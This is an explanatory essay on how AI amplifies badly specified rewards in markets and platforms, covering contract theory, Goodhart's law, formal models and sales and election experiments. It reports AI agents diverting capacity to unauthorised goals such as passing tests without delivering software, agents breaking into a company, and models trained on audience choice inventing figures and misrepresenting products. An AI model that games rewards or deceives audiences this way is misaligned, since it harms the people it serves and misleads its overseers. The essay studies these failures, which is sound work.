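# Building human values into the incentives of AI-mediated markets and platforms, and how AI makes badly specified incentives worse

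## How a value becomes a reward, and what gets lost

Markets, online platforms and public allocation schemes steer people largely through what they reward. A seller earns more by appearing near the top of search results, and a video reaches a bigger audience if its first viewers keep watching. Many of these systems now use AI. An *AI-mediated system* is a market, platform or institution in which AI ranks, matches, prices, negotiates or produces what the participants exchange. The *participants* are the people, firms and, increasingly, *AI agents* that respond to the reward. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal on someone's behalf.

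Rewards of this kind capture only part of what people value. Economists have studied this gap between reward and value for decades as a problem of contracts and delegation, and AI researchers ran into it again when they trained systems to maximise numerical rewards. AI-mediated systems raise the further questions of whether AI makes the gap more harmful, and whether designers of markets and platforms can write more of what people value into their rules and payments.

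### From connection to quarterly revenue

Suppose a woman opens a social media app because she wants to feel close to friends who live far away. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) traces what happens to that wish. The recommender system, the software that picks the posts she sees, reduces it to *engagement*, meaning measured activity such as clicks, replies and time spent. The company that runs the app counts daily active users, and investors in financial markets look at quarterly revenue. The paper uses this example to argue for more structured models of value. It does not measure how much is lost at each step, but the example is still useful for seeing who chooses which measure.

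The platform's engineers and managers choose engagement because the app logs it instantly for every user and a ranking algorithm can learn from it. In economists' terms, the platform is the *principal*, the party that wants something done and sets a reward for it. Engagement is a *proxy*, a measured quantity that the principal rewards in place of the thing valued. Engagement data leaves out the reason for the activity. Forty minutes a user spends catching up with an old friend can leave much the same record as forty minutes of scrolling that she later regrets. Edelman and colleagues make this point about choice data in general, where someone who puts career before relationships looks identical whether ambition or social pressure drives the choice.

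Executives choose daily active users as the metric, which investors can follow from quarter to quarter. It counts people, so it leaves out how they spent their time and why. Advertisers then pay for impressions (single showings of an ad), and an impression counts the same whether or not the user meant to be on the app at that hour.

Investors see the figures at the end of the chain. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reported revenue of $60.80 billion for the second quarter of 2026, up 28% from a year earlier. The number of people using its apps daily grew by only 3%, to 3.60 billion. Ad impressions rose by 14% and the average price per ad by 12%. Since 1.14 × 1.12 is about 1.28, more ads at higher prices account for practically all of the revenue growth. Very roughly, each daily user saw 10% more ads. These figures don't show whether users felt closer to their friends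 than before.

The first quarter followed the same pattern, with revenue up 33% and daily users up 4%. Meta (2026) also reported slightly fewer daily users than in the previous quarter, which it attributed to internet disruptions in Iran and a restriction on WhatsApp in Russia. People adopt proxies because they often track the underlying value, and the number of daily users probably did so fairly well in this case, since people who lose internet access also lose touch with their friends.

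Real institutions do not form a strict hierarchy, as Edelman and colleagues caution, and information about value need not shrink at every step. For example, a company can survey its users and learn things that are not in its click logs. *Value elicitation* is the general term for procedures for finding out what people consider important, as distinct from what they click on or buy.

The formula that ranks posts and the rules for sharing advertising money together form a *mechanism*, a rule that turns what participants do or report into outcomes and payments. People who post for a living adapt to it. If short, angry videos reach the most people, a creator who would rather make long, calm ones loses viewers by switching when others don't. An *equilibrium* is a state in which no participant gains by changing only their own behaviour, and participants may dislike the one they are in.

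*Market design* means choosing rules so that self-interested behaviour produces a desired result. Standard examples are kidney exchange, which swaps donors among patients whose own willing donors are incompatible, and the assignment of pupils to schools. Edelman and colleagues list both, alongside engagement-maximising feeds, as systems that rely on preferences alone. That criticism seems a little harsh for kidney exchange, where what patients ask for is close to what they need.

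### Rewarding A while hoping for B

The management scholar Steven Kerr gave the general problem its best-known name in a 1975 paper, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. In one of his examples, universities hope for good teaching but reward research and publication, so academics who neglect their students are doing what the reward encourages. This is *incentive misspecification*, in which a reward leaves out or wrongly weighs part of what the principal or society values. The social media platform likewise hopes for connection but rewards engagement.

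Kerr advised organisations to reward the behaviour they want, and his advice has drawn at least two objections. Boettger and Greer (1994) reply in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and may then have good reason to reward one thing and hope for another. In their example, a police department may need its officers to do something close to social work. If they are right, a mismatch between reward and hope justifies a closer look but does not by itself prove a mistake.

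*On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) argues that much of the accounting and control literature that followed Kerr reduced the reward system to pay plans and assumed that measuring and paying for a behaviour was enough to obtain it. Corporations have other ways to influence behaviour. A platform dealing with millions of strangers probably has fewer such options than an employer does. The objection is therefore more worrying for platforms, because correcting the formula may be most of what they can do and may not be enough.

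In Kerr's cases the principal rewards the wrong thing from the start. A measure can also be a good guide until someone makes it a target. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), the economist Charles Goodhart recalls that central banks in the early 1970s adopted targets for the stock of money to control inflation. There are several ways to count money, and each country picked the one that had so far shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart grants that the oil shock and the property boom and bust would have disturbed them anyway, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

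At a conference in Sydney that year he remarked that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". He calls this a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, so it shouldn't be treated as a theorem. He gives two reasons why it often holds. People whose behaviour a target is meant to control have an incentive to change that behaviour to meet the target. The authorities also want to show success, so they may not step in when they notice someone manipulating the result. Similarly, a company that reports daily active users to its shareholders has a reason to tolerate whatever inflates the count.

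Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's words of 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* notes that she was writing about examination performance. Her wording is memorable but too strong, since plenty of targets do some good. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes how optimising a metric can improve a system until further optimisation has no effect or does harm. By that account, the outcome depends a great deal on how hard participants optimise for the metric.

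### Why no reward is complete

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that it is routinely impossible to write a reward that covers everything. They borrow the argument from the study of contracts. A complete contingent contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world, an ideal that economists and lawyers think real contracts hardly ever reach. Even a seemingly complete agreement, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

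Contracts have gaps for several reasons, and most of them carry over to AI:

- Nobody can think of every circumstance. When OpenAI rewarded a system with the points in a boat-racing video game, its researchers did not foresee that the system would score highly by circling around the targets and never finishing the race.
- Thinking and drafting cost money, and at some point the designers stop.
- Some things that matter are beyond the reach of an enforcer. A court cannot verify them, or, in the AI case, no known technique can turn them into something a system learns.
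- The parties may leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate once they know more or to let a judge fill it.

People work under incomplete contracts all the time. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain how this works using the example of a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward has no term for vases. A human worker whose contract also leaves out vases would walk around it, because norms, courts and common sense add implied terms to her contract. If she broke the vase, her employer might charge her for it or fire her, other employers might hear of it, and she would probably feel ashamed.

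The worker can predict what her community would condemn in the circumstances. A rule against breaking things would not give the robot the same ability. If the boxes held medical equipment that trauma patients urgently needed, nobody would care about the vase, unless it was sacred to those patients. The two authors conjecture that any robust solution for AI will need some similar access to norms outside the reward.

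The paper predates AI agents built on large language models, which have learned from a vast amount of text about how people expect each other to behave. A current system could very likely predict that people object to broken vases, which weakens the example. But the paper asks for an agent that can both predict what a community would condemn and give that prediction weight when choosing an action. Training on text plausibly helps a good deal with prediction, but it does much less to determine how much weight the agent gives it, particularly once a principal has trained or instructed the agent to raise sales. Fines and lost reputation deter people, but the paper concedes that such penalties seem difficult to transfer to AI.

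Contract theory also offers a remedy that doesn't require a better measure, which is to weaken the reward for what can be measured. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw this from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who studied agents with several tasks, only some of them measurable. A strong reward for the measurable task draws effort away from the rest. Paying teachers by test scores encourages test preparation at the expense of creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may do better. Similarly, paying mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to recommend unnecessary ones. For a platform, this would mean that putting less weight on engagement can help even if nobody has found a way to measure connection.

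Another remedy is to "sell the firm to the agent", which means letting whoever makes the decisions bear all the resulting gains and losses. For Facebook's news feed, this would mean rewarding the algorithm for everything that users and advertisers, and hence Facebook, care about, instead of for short-term clicks. The resulting feed might be much better for Facebook.

### The operator's goals and society's

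Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, distinguish *direct alignment*, in which an AI system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, from *social alignment*, in which its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone the system affects. In their example, a man called Mark builds a recommender to maximise engagement and finds that it increases political polarisation. If this dismays him, direct alignment has failed because he specified his goal too narrowly. If he doesn't mind and keeps running it, the same software is doing what he wants while causing the same harm, and the failure is one of social alignment.

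The remedies differ, though, because a dismayed Mark needs better engineering while an indifferent Mark needs a reason to change course. The polarisation is an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction. Korinek and Balwit look to social norms, laws and taxes to supply that reason. Selling the firm to the algorithm would supply it only where the harm eventually hurt the firm too.

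Society's goals are not a complete specification either. Korinek and Balwit cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no general method, short of dictatorship, turns individual preferences into a complete and consistent social ranking. They settle for a partial ranking of the choices on which nearly everyone agrees. That ranking also allows some harm to others, such as when a company improves its AI system and takes customers from a rival, which most societies accept as competition.

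In theory, market prices can add up what different people value. The first welfare theorem holds that if people can trade everything they care about, including effects on third parties, under perfect competition, then nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat this as a form of alignment and then list its limits. People cannot fully trade some of the things they value, such as fair treatment or the care of their own children. The market also weights each person's wishes by what that person owned at the start. Even an ideal market would therefore reward serving the rich more than serving the poor, and a platform that maximises revenue applies the same weighting.

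### Where AI enters

These problems all existed before AI. The claim to test is *amplification*, meaning that a given misspecified incentive does more harm when AI is the participant, the tool or the rule-setter.

An AI agent that participates in a market pursues the reward itself. Edelman and colleagues expect trading bots to follow the letter of financial regulation while violating its spirit. A human trader can do the same, but may hesitate for the sort of reasons that lead the worker to walk around the vase.

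When people use AI as a tool, it reduces the effort needed to pursue rewards they were already pursuing. Korinek and Balwit give the example of surveillance. When watching people took a lot of labour, governments reserved it for high-value targets such as suspected serious criminals. A legal limit on mass surveillance would have been redundant because the labour required already limited it. Once AI could do the watching at scale, new limits became necessary.

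As a rule-setter, AI determines what other participants receive, such as a place in the feed, a price or a rate of pay. One system can have more than one role. A recommender is optimized for the engagement target its company set, and in doing so it sets the reward that creators pursue, so an error in the company's target affects creators too.

AI may also reduce the harm. Bias in lending was hard to establish when individual loan officers made the decisions, and Korinek and Balwit think it is easier to establish with algorithms. So a harmful outcome on a platform that uses AI is not by itself evidence that AI made the harm worse. To show that, we would have to compare the outcome with what the same incentive would have done without AI, and few sources of evidence allow a clean comparison.

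A formal model can show that a harm follows from stated assumptions, and a simulation can show that particular AI agents produce it under a reward the researchers chose. Market data and court records can show that something like that harm has happened to real firms and customers, but they usually don't isolate the cause. A field experiment can isolate the cause, but only on one platform and while the experiment runs. A study that asks people what they value can indicate what a reward should track. A laboratory vote can show which of several rules, some designed by AI, people prefer when the stakes are small.

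## Formal models of why stronger optimisation can make a bad incentive worse

Economists and computer scientists have built several models in which a participant pursues an incomplete reward. The models differ mainly in what, if anything, limits the harm as the participant gets better at earning the reward.

### Paying for the measurable part of a job

The advice to weaken rewards for measurable work goes back to Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They wanted to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage, even where they have good, objective measures of output. Standard theory treated pay as a trade-off between motivating workers and exposing them to risk, which made fixed wages in such cases hard to explain.

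Most jobs have several parts, and a bonus for one part also draws attention away from the others. A factory worker on piece rates has a reason to make more items and take less care over each. Even if inspectors can check the quality, the worker may neglect the machines. The same worry applies to paying teachers by test scores. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

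In the model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each task. Write the list of efforts as t. The effort costs the worker C(t) and brings the principal a benefit of B(t). The principal sees only noisy signals of effort, and pays a base wage plus a rate for each signal, with the rates collected in a list α. The best contract maximises

B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

where r measures how much the worker dislikes risk and Σ describes the noise in the signals. The last term is the cost of making someone's income depend on luck. The principal also faces a constraint, which is that the worker will choose whatever efforts maximise expected pay minus personal cost. The base wage drops out because it only divides the total between the two of them.

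Suppose now that the worker's cost depends only on the total attention spent on all tasks. A higher rate for one task then draws attention from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the case for rewarding any one task weakens as performance in the competing tasks gets harder to measure, and that a fixed wage can be the best contract. This can happen even when workers respond strongly to incentive pay, and a stronger response diverts more attention.

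The constraint implies that workers on a fixed wage, where every rate is zero, choose the levels of effort they find least burdensome. The contract therefore works only for people who would do a reasonable amount of each task anyway, perhaps from habit or professional pride, as most teachers probably would. A recommender system has no such habits, and without an objective it would rank posts in no particular order. Weakening its reward is useful only if something else, such as a second objective or its earlier training, also guides its rankings.

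Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe ways to protect unmeasured work. A principal can encourage a task by rewarding it or by making competing tasks less attractive, so restrictions can replace rewards. This is why an employer might let a salesperson on commission run personal errands during the day but forbid an official on a fixed salary to do so. Employers can also put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and use strong incentives only in the first. A platform could in principle do the same by setting a demanding target for its spam filter and a weak one for the system that ranks posts.

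Ownership also affects how safe a strong incentive is. A manager with a large sales bonus may run down the shop, because its future value is hard to measure. Someone who owns the shop bears that loss, so strong sales incentives are safer. The two economists think this helps explain why franchisees face strong incentives while managers of identical company-owned stores often have none. Selling the firm to the agent works the same way, but ownership protects only what affects the value of the asset.

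### Most of the harm comes at the end

The multitask model explains why a reward can misdirect effort. A small numerical example illustrates how the damage depends on how strongly the reward influences effort.

Suppose a company has 8 units of resources and puts a units into sales and b into after-sales service. The value to the principal is √a + √b, so each further unit of either is worth less than the one before. An even split gives the principal the most value, but the principal rewards only a.

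| Sales (a) | Service (b) | Value | Loss compared with an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4.00 | – |
| 5 | 3 | 3.97 | 1% |
| 7 | 1 | 3.65 | 9% |
| 8 | 0 | 2.83 | 29% |

Moving the first unit from service to sales causes a loss of 0.03. Moving the last unit causes a loss of 0.82, about 70% of the total, because service becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer.

Suppose human managers stop at (5, 3) because they have other things to do and dislike ignoring customers. The loss is only 1%, so the principal would hardly notice that the reward is wrong. If an AI agent then pursues the same reward all the way to (8, 0), the loss rises to 29%, although the incentive has not changed. This is the simplest form of amplification. Years of tolerable results under a crude reward are therefore fairly weak evidence about what the reward will do under stronger optimisation.

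The starting point also matters. The value at (1, 7) is 3.65, the same as at (7, 1). A company that has neglected sales gains from rewarding them until it reaches the even split, after which further optimisation does harm.

So far the total has stayed fixed, but AI may also increase it. If everything goes into sales, the value is the square root of the total, so it returns to 4 when the total reaches 16. Doubling the resources therefore exactly offsets the complete neglect of service. Beyond 16, the principal is better off than at the start, even with a bad reward and a participant that exploits it fully. But an even split of 16 would have been worth 5.66, so the bad reward still loses 29% of the possible value.

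A more capable AI agent may be better at moving resources towards whatever is rewarded, which makes a misspecified incentive more harmful. It may also be better at producing more in total, which can leave everybody better off under the same incentive. Real systems do both, so the result depends on which effect is larger. The same arithmetic applies to the multitask problem, where a bonus that sends all attention to sales is better than a fixed wage with an even split only if it more than doubles total attention.

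This fairly optimistic conclusion depends on how much people need the neglected thing. With logarithms instead of square roots, the value is log a + log b, which equals its starting level whenever a × b = 16. If b falls to 0.01, a has to reach 1,600, and as b approaches zero, the required a grows without limit. After-sales service is probably closer to the square-root case, while safe drinking water is closer to the logarithmic one.

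### When a reward omits something

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a much more general version of the first half of this example. In its model, the principal's utility rises with each of L attributes of the world, and a constraint limits which combinations of attributes are feasible. The reward depends on fewer than L of these attributes. An optimiser increases the reward step by step, either towards its highest feasible value or, if there is none, without limit. The proof needs no other assumption about the route the optimiser takes.

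One illustration is a recommender whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose the feed starts with 1 unit of each rewarded attribute and 7 of each omitted one, for a utility of 16. As the optimiser shifts resources, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls and, if the omitted attributes cannot go below zero, ends at about 14.1 with both at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find a similar pattern whichever two attributes the designers reward, with utility eventually falling below its starting level.

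Their main theorem starts from any level of utility, however low, which we can call u. It gives two conditions under which complete optimisation of any reward that omits an attribute takes utility down to u or lower:

- If we push the world far enough in any direction, the result must be either infeasible or worse than u. Formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded, and this must hold for every choice of u. Diminishing returns are the typical reason why it would.
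- At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough before it hits a floor.

The proof starts with the set of feasible states whose utility is at least u. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest reward score. If an omitted attribute in that state is above its floor, reducing it slightly frees resources to raise a rewarded attribute. The new state is feasible and has a higher score, because the loss doesn't affect the reward. The highest feasible score is therefore above any score available at utility u or more, so an optimiser that gets close enough to it must have reached a state with utility below u.

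The first condition is also necessary. When it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct a reward and a path along which the optimiser does as well as possible while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

In the square-root example, b stops at zero, where the principal still has a utility of 2.83, so the second condition fails for any outcome worse than that. The theorem is therefore most worrying for things that can get very bad, and much less worrying for things people could do without.

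Two of the theorem's assumptions seem strong for a market. First, the constraint ties all the attributes together, so that a large enough gain in one always requires a loss in another. But some things a platform's reward omits, such as the readability of its help pages, hardly compete with engagement. Second, the constraint stays fixed, which rules out the growth that helped the principal in the square-root example. The theorem also concerns only the end of the process, so it doesn't show how soon utility would start to fall in a real system.

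### Limiting the impact or changing the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to make the optimiser keep everything the reward omits at its current level, so that any gain in the reward is also a gain in utility. In the square-root example, suppose the total grows from 8 to 16 while a rule keeps service at 4. Sales rise to 12 and the value rises to 5.46, close to the best possible 5.66. Without the rule, the principal gets 4.

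It is difficult to keep the optimiser from affecting a large and mostly unknown set of attributes. A principal who could list them all would already have done much of the work of specifying a complete reward. Regulators already limit effects on single attributes they know about, as with a cap on emissions, but the theorem requires only one neglected attribute with a low enough floor.

The other remedy is for the principal to review the state of the world at regular intervals and either adjust the reward or switch the optimiser off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the optimiser might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a rewarded one before the first review. If that could happen, the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once.

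To get a better guarantee, the two researchers assume that the optimiser is *efficient*, meaning it takes from the omitted attributes only what it can turn into a higher reward. The principal should then reward the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is the extra utility from a small increase in an attribute, divided by the resources that increase uses. At a starting point of 1 unit of sales and 7 of service, sales has a sensitivity of 0.50 and service has 0.19, so the principal should reward sales. The two sensitivities are equal at the even split, and the principal should stop there.

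This works only if the optimiser changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't interfere with their ability to change the reward. A faster AI system weakens the remedy unless reviews speed up too. The principal also needs a rough idea of how much each omitted attribute currently matters. For community well-being, getting that estimate is most of the original problem. Combining both remedies leads in theory to the best possible state, but requires the assumptions of both.

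I would expect periodic review to be the more practical remedy for platforms, which already adjust their ranking formulas.

### When prices push back

In the models so far, nothing restrains the optimiser as what it neglects becomes scarce. In a market, scarcity usually raises prices. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) examines how far this restrains AI agents whose objectives differ from those of their owners.

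His economy has many small, identical firms. Each owns an amount A of AI capacity and delegates it to an AI agent, which puts part of it into useful work and diverts the rest, b, to an unauthorised task. A coding agent might, for example, spend computing power on passing performance tests without delivering the software. The owner knows what the agent is after but cannot enforce how it uses the capacity. After the agent has decided, the owner hires workers and the firm produces. The agent maximises

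m(X) × Π(A − b) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀)

Here Π is the firm's profit and m(X) is the share of it that the firm can expect to keep, which depends on total diversion X across all firms. The second term is the agent's score on the unauthorised task, where ψ is the weight on that score and b₀ sets how quickly the benefit of further diversion shrinks. Unlike the optimiser in the omitted-attribute theorem, this agent has an objective that also includes real performance. It diverts capacity until one more unit would reduce expected profit by as much as it adds to the score.

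If all the agents divert more, firms have less useful AI for people to work with, so they want fewer workers at the going wage. Because the supply of labour is fixed, the wage falls until everyone has a job again. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to divert less. This restraint from prices limits the damage, but output, wages and dividends all still end up lower than before.

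Shared risk has the opposite effect. Diversion makes a loss that hits all firms more likely, such as an attack that spreads through common systems. Pinter cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In the model, such a loss destroys part of every firm's income but does not reduce the agents' scores. When other agents divert more, each agent expects its own firm to keep less profit, so useful work becomes less attractive relative to raising its score. This feedback would disappear if the loss reduced the scores in the same proportion.

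The feedback can produce more than one equilibrium. Agents who expect little diversion think profits are safe, so they find useful work worthwhile and divert little, while agents who expect a lot of diversion think profits are unsafe and divert a lot. In one numerical example, the economy has equilibria with about 3%, 35% and 87% of capacity diverted. The middle one is unstable because a small error in expectations grows until the economy reaches one of the other two. The chance of a common loss is about 14% in the low-diversion equilibrium and 99% in the high-diversion one. The example is extreme because the loss destroys 99% of output. Milder or less likely losses can leave only one equilibrium.

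The same example shows that an AI agent can have a misaligned objective without acting on it. Up to a weight of 0.020 on the score, no agent diverts anything as long as the others don't. But the bad equilibrium exists once the weight exceeds about 0.0167, and above 0.0272 it is the only one. A small increase in the weight near 0.0272 could cause a sudden jump in diversion. As with the managers who stopped at (5, 3), a period with little or no diversion is weaker evidence of safety than we might hope.

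Prices also complicate the policy conclusions. With one sector, owners install too much AI capacity because each ignores the effect of everyone's expansion on wages and shared risk. With two sectors, this can reverse. More AI capacity for producing consumer devices makes software relatively scarce, which raises its price and can draw software agents back to useful work. In Pinter's example, a charge on AI capacity raises welfare in one sector and lowers it in the other.

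Rising wages also partly offset the gains from better checking of the agents. Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, which reduces the weight on the score. If one firm does this, it gets more useful work from its agent. If all firms do it, useful production expands, and competition for the same workers raises wages. Useful AI work then becomes less profitable, and some of the diversion returns. Without shared risk, owners would buy slightly too much verification, because each counts on a benefit that the wage increase partly cancels. With shared risk, more verification also makes a common loss less likely, and the net effect on welfare can be positive or negative.

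In the model, moving a little money from AI capacity to verification raises welfare, because it reduces diversion without sacrificing useful production. But more checking doesn't necessarily help if nothing else changes. That result depends on a fixed supply of labour, so it would probably be weaker where firms can easily find more workers.

Pinter had no data on how much capacity real AI agents divert, so he asked four AI models, one each from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok families. He could not verify their exact versions. Each model assessed an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms over one year, and did so three times. Their central answers imply a single equilibrium, with 1% to 7% of capacity diverted and a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of a common loss. Shared risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

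These numbers are opinions from systems of the kind under study, so they should carry little weight. As Pinter points out, the low level of diversion is also largely an input, because he asked the models how much diversion there would be without shared risk. Two of the 36 more detailed scenarios the models supplied imply probabilities of a common loss of about 68% and 83%. The formal model is a good reason to take both price restraint and shared risk seriously, but we can't yet use it to determine which is stronger.

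### Learning what to pay

Pinter's owners know what their agents want, but a platform or regulator often has to find out what its participants want. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) considers what a principal can guarantee in that position. A participant's actions affect both the principal and the future state of the environment. The principal cannot choose those actions but can offer a payment for each one.

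The proposed method has two phases. In the first, the principal looks for the smallest payment that would make the participant choose a given action in a given state. It offers one amount over a batch of rounds, then lowers the offer if the participant usually took the action and raises it otherwise. Each batch halves the range in which the right payment can lie.

In the second phase, the principal uses a standard learning algorithm to find which of the participant's actions are worth paying for. The smallest sufficient payment equals what the participant gives up by taking the action, so a principal who pays it takes the participant's loss into account. It then serves the principal's own interest to seek the highest combined payoff for the two of them.

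The guarantee is that the total shortfall from the best possible welfare grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero, though this can take a long time. If the total shortfall grew like the number of rounds to the power 0.8, halving the average would take 32 times as many rounds. A platform might well have enough interactions for that, but a regulator that revises its rules once a year would not.

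The guarantee also requires a participant that learns to do nearly as well as it could under whatever payments the principal offers, and an environment that keeps returning to every state. Helou reports that earlier work found no comparable guarantee without some restriction on how participants respond. A sophisticated AI agent might refuse good early offers to make the principal believe it needs larger payments. The paper's formal condition on the participant also has a gap. Read literally, it compares the participant with the policy that would be best without payments, so a participant could meet the condition while ignoring every offer. The proof seems to need a comparison that includes the payments.

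A more basic limit is that welfare counts only the rewards of the principal and the participant. In a small simulation, a learning agent can hurry to its goal and pollute, or take a detour that cleans up. A flat subsidy for the detour raises welfare and reduces pollution, but pollution already lowers the principal's reward in this simulation. If pollution harmed only the neighbours, the principal would have no reason to pay for the detour, even if it had learned exactly which payments would work. Learning can reduce the principal's uncertainty about the participant, but it doesn't add an omitted attribute, such as harm to neighbours, to the principal's reward.

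### Institutions that needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that markets and governments serve people as well as they do partly because they have needed people. This may help explain why incomplete rewards have not done more harm. The paper gives no formal model for this argument, but it fits the omitted-attribute theorem rather well.

They distinguish two ways people keep institutions responsive to their interests. One is explicit, through votes, strikes, boycotts and consumer choice. The other is implicit and comes from the institutions' dependence on human work. Firms need workers, who spend their wages on what firms sell. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that wants a productive workforce has a reason to pay for schools even if it doesn't care about children, and one that relies on human soldiers has to worry that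 they will refuse an order to shoot.

An institution that depends on people has to keep some of the things its reward omits above a minimum level. A ruler who rewards only revenue, for example, cannot let the population starve if the revenue comes from their work. If AI systems do the work instead, that minimum falls and the second condition of the theorem becomes easier to meet, even if the institution's goals stay the same.

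Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems may follow existing bad incentives more effectively. They argue that competition would make this process hard to stop, since firms and states that keep people in charge could lose to those that don't. Their closest historical comparison is the *rentier state*, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. It needs less tax from its citizens and can use its wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal. They fear that people could eventually lose all ability to influence outcomes, and possibly the ability to survive.

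Kulveit and colleagues see limits to how well institutions can check each other. If AI weakens workers' position in the economy, voters can make the state tax AI profits and share them out, but they argue that this moves the problem from the economy to politics. Citizens who live on state payments depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. Influence between institutions can also do harm, as when the tobacco industry used its money to shape both policy and public attitudes.

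Their answer shows that checks can fail, but not that they will. Oil wealth has not had the same effect everywhere. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though it also continued to tax its citizens. This suggests that explicit control can survive a considerable loss of dependence if it starts out strong.

Pinter's economic model is a partial counterpoint, because less dependence on labour does not necessarily lead its AI agents to neglect their owners' goals. In one variant, AI takes over more tasks, so the share that needs labour falls from 65% to 55%, while AI capacity stays fixed. The restraint from wages weakens, as expected from the disempowerment argument. But useful AI work also becomes more rewarding, and diversion falls from 11.4% to 6.6% of capacity.

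Workers still do worse in that variant, with wages falling by about 11% while output rises by 5%. The model also assumes that all wages and dividends go to people, and it has no government that could stop responding to their interests. It can therefore address whether AI agents serve the owners of firms, but not whether those owners or the state would keep serving people whose work they no longer need.

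## Experiments with AI agents rewarded for sales, votes, attention or deals

The formal models assume that an optimiser will give up anything its reward omits. It is less clear that this applies to language models, because their developers usually train them to be truthful. Several experiments test how language models behave when they compete for customers, voters or good deals.

### Training models to win over an audience

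In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), language models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. An audience read two competing messages and chose one. The models had instructions to be persuasive but to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article. Their training reward, however, depended only on the audience's choice, not on accuracy.

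The audience was simulated too, with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, playing 20 characters, apparently including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the messages. Both are small by current standards, with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) each.

El and Zou used two training methods. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model writes two messages about the same product, the audience votes, and training makes the model more likely to produce the winner. The loser is discarded. *Text feedback* also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages. It minimises the average of

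−log π(m* | a) − Σᵢ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)

where a is the product, candidate or article, m₁ and m₂ are the two messages, m* is the winner, tᵢ is the comment from audience member i, and π is the probability the model gives to a text. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the first term.

Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on new material, and GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content. The table pairs each gain with the harm from the same training run. Arrows show the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after training. The "other harm" is misrepresentation for sales, populist language for elections and encouragement of unsafe behaviour for social media.

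| Task | Model and method | Contests won | Invented figures | Other harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen, rejection | 50.1% | – | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Sales | Qwen, feedback | 50.5% | – | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama, rejection | 56.3% | – | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama, feedback | 55.9% | – | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection | 52.4% | 5.70% → 6.97% | 26.69% → 30.01% |
| Elections | Qwen, feedback | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% | 26.69% → 29.87% |
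| Elections | Llama, rejection | 54.2% | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.45% |
| Elections | Llama, feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media | Qwen, rejection | 55.4% | 1.66% → 3.97% | 1.60% → 1.69% |
| Social media | Qwen, feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | 1.60% → 1.86% |
| Social media | Llama, rejection | 52.8% | 7.78% → 6.64% | 0.98% → 1.24% |
| Social media | Llama, feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

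The best-known figures from this experiment combine results from different runs. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, where misrepresentation rose by only 5.7% of its starting rate. The deception figure comes from Llama with text feedback, where sales rose 5.9 points. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain of 4.9 points with harms from a Qwen run that gained 2.4 points. Llama's own run had 26% more invented figures and 8.5% more populist language. The social media figures all come from the same run.

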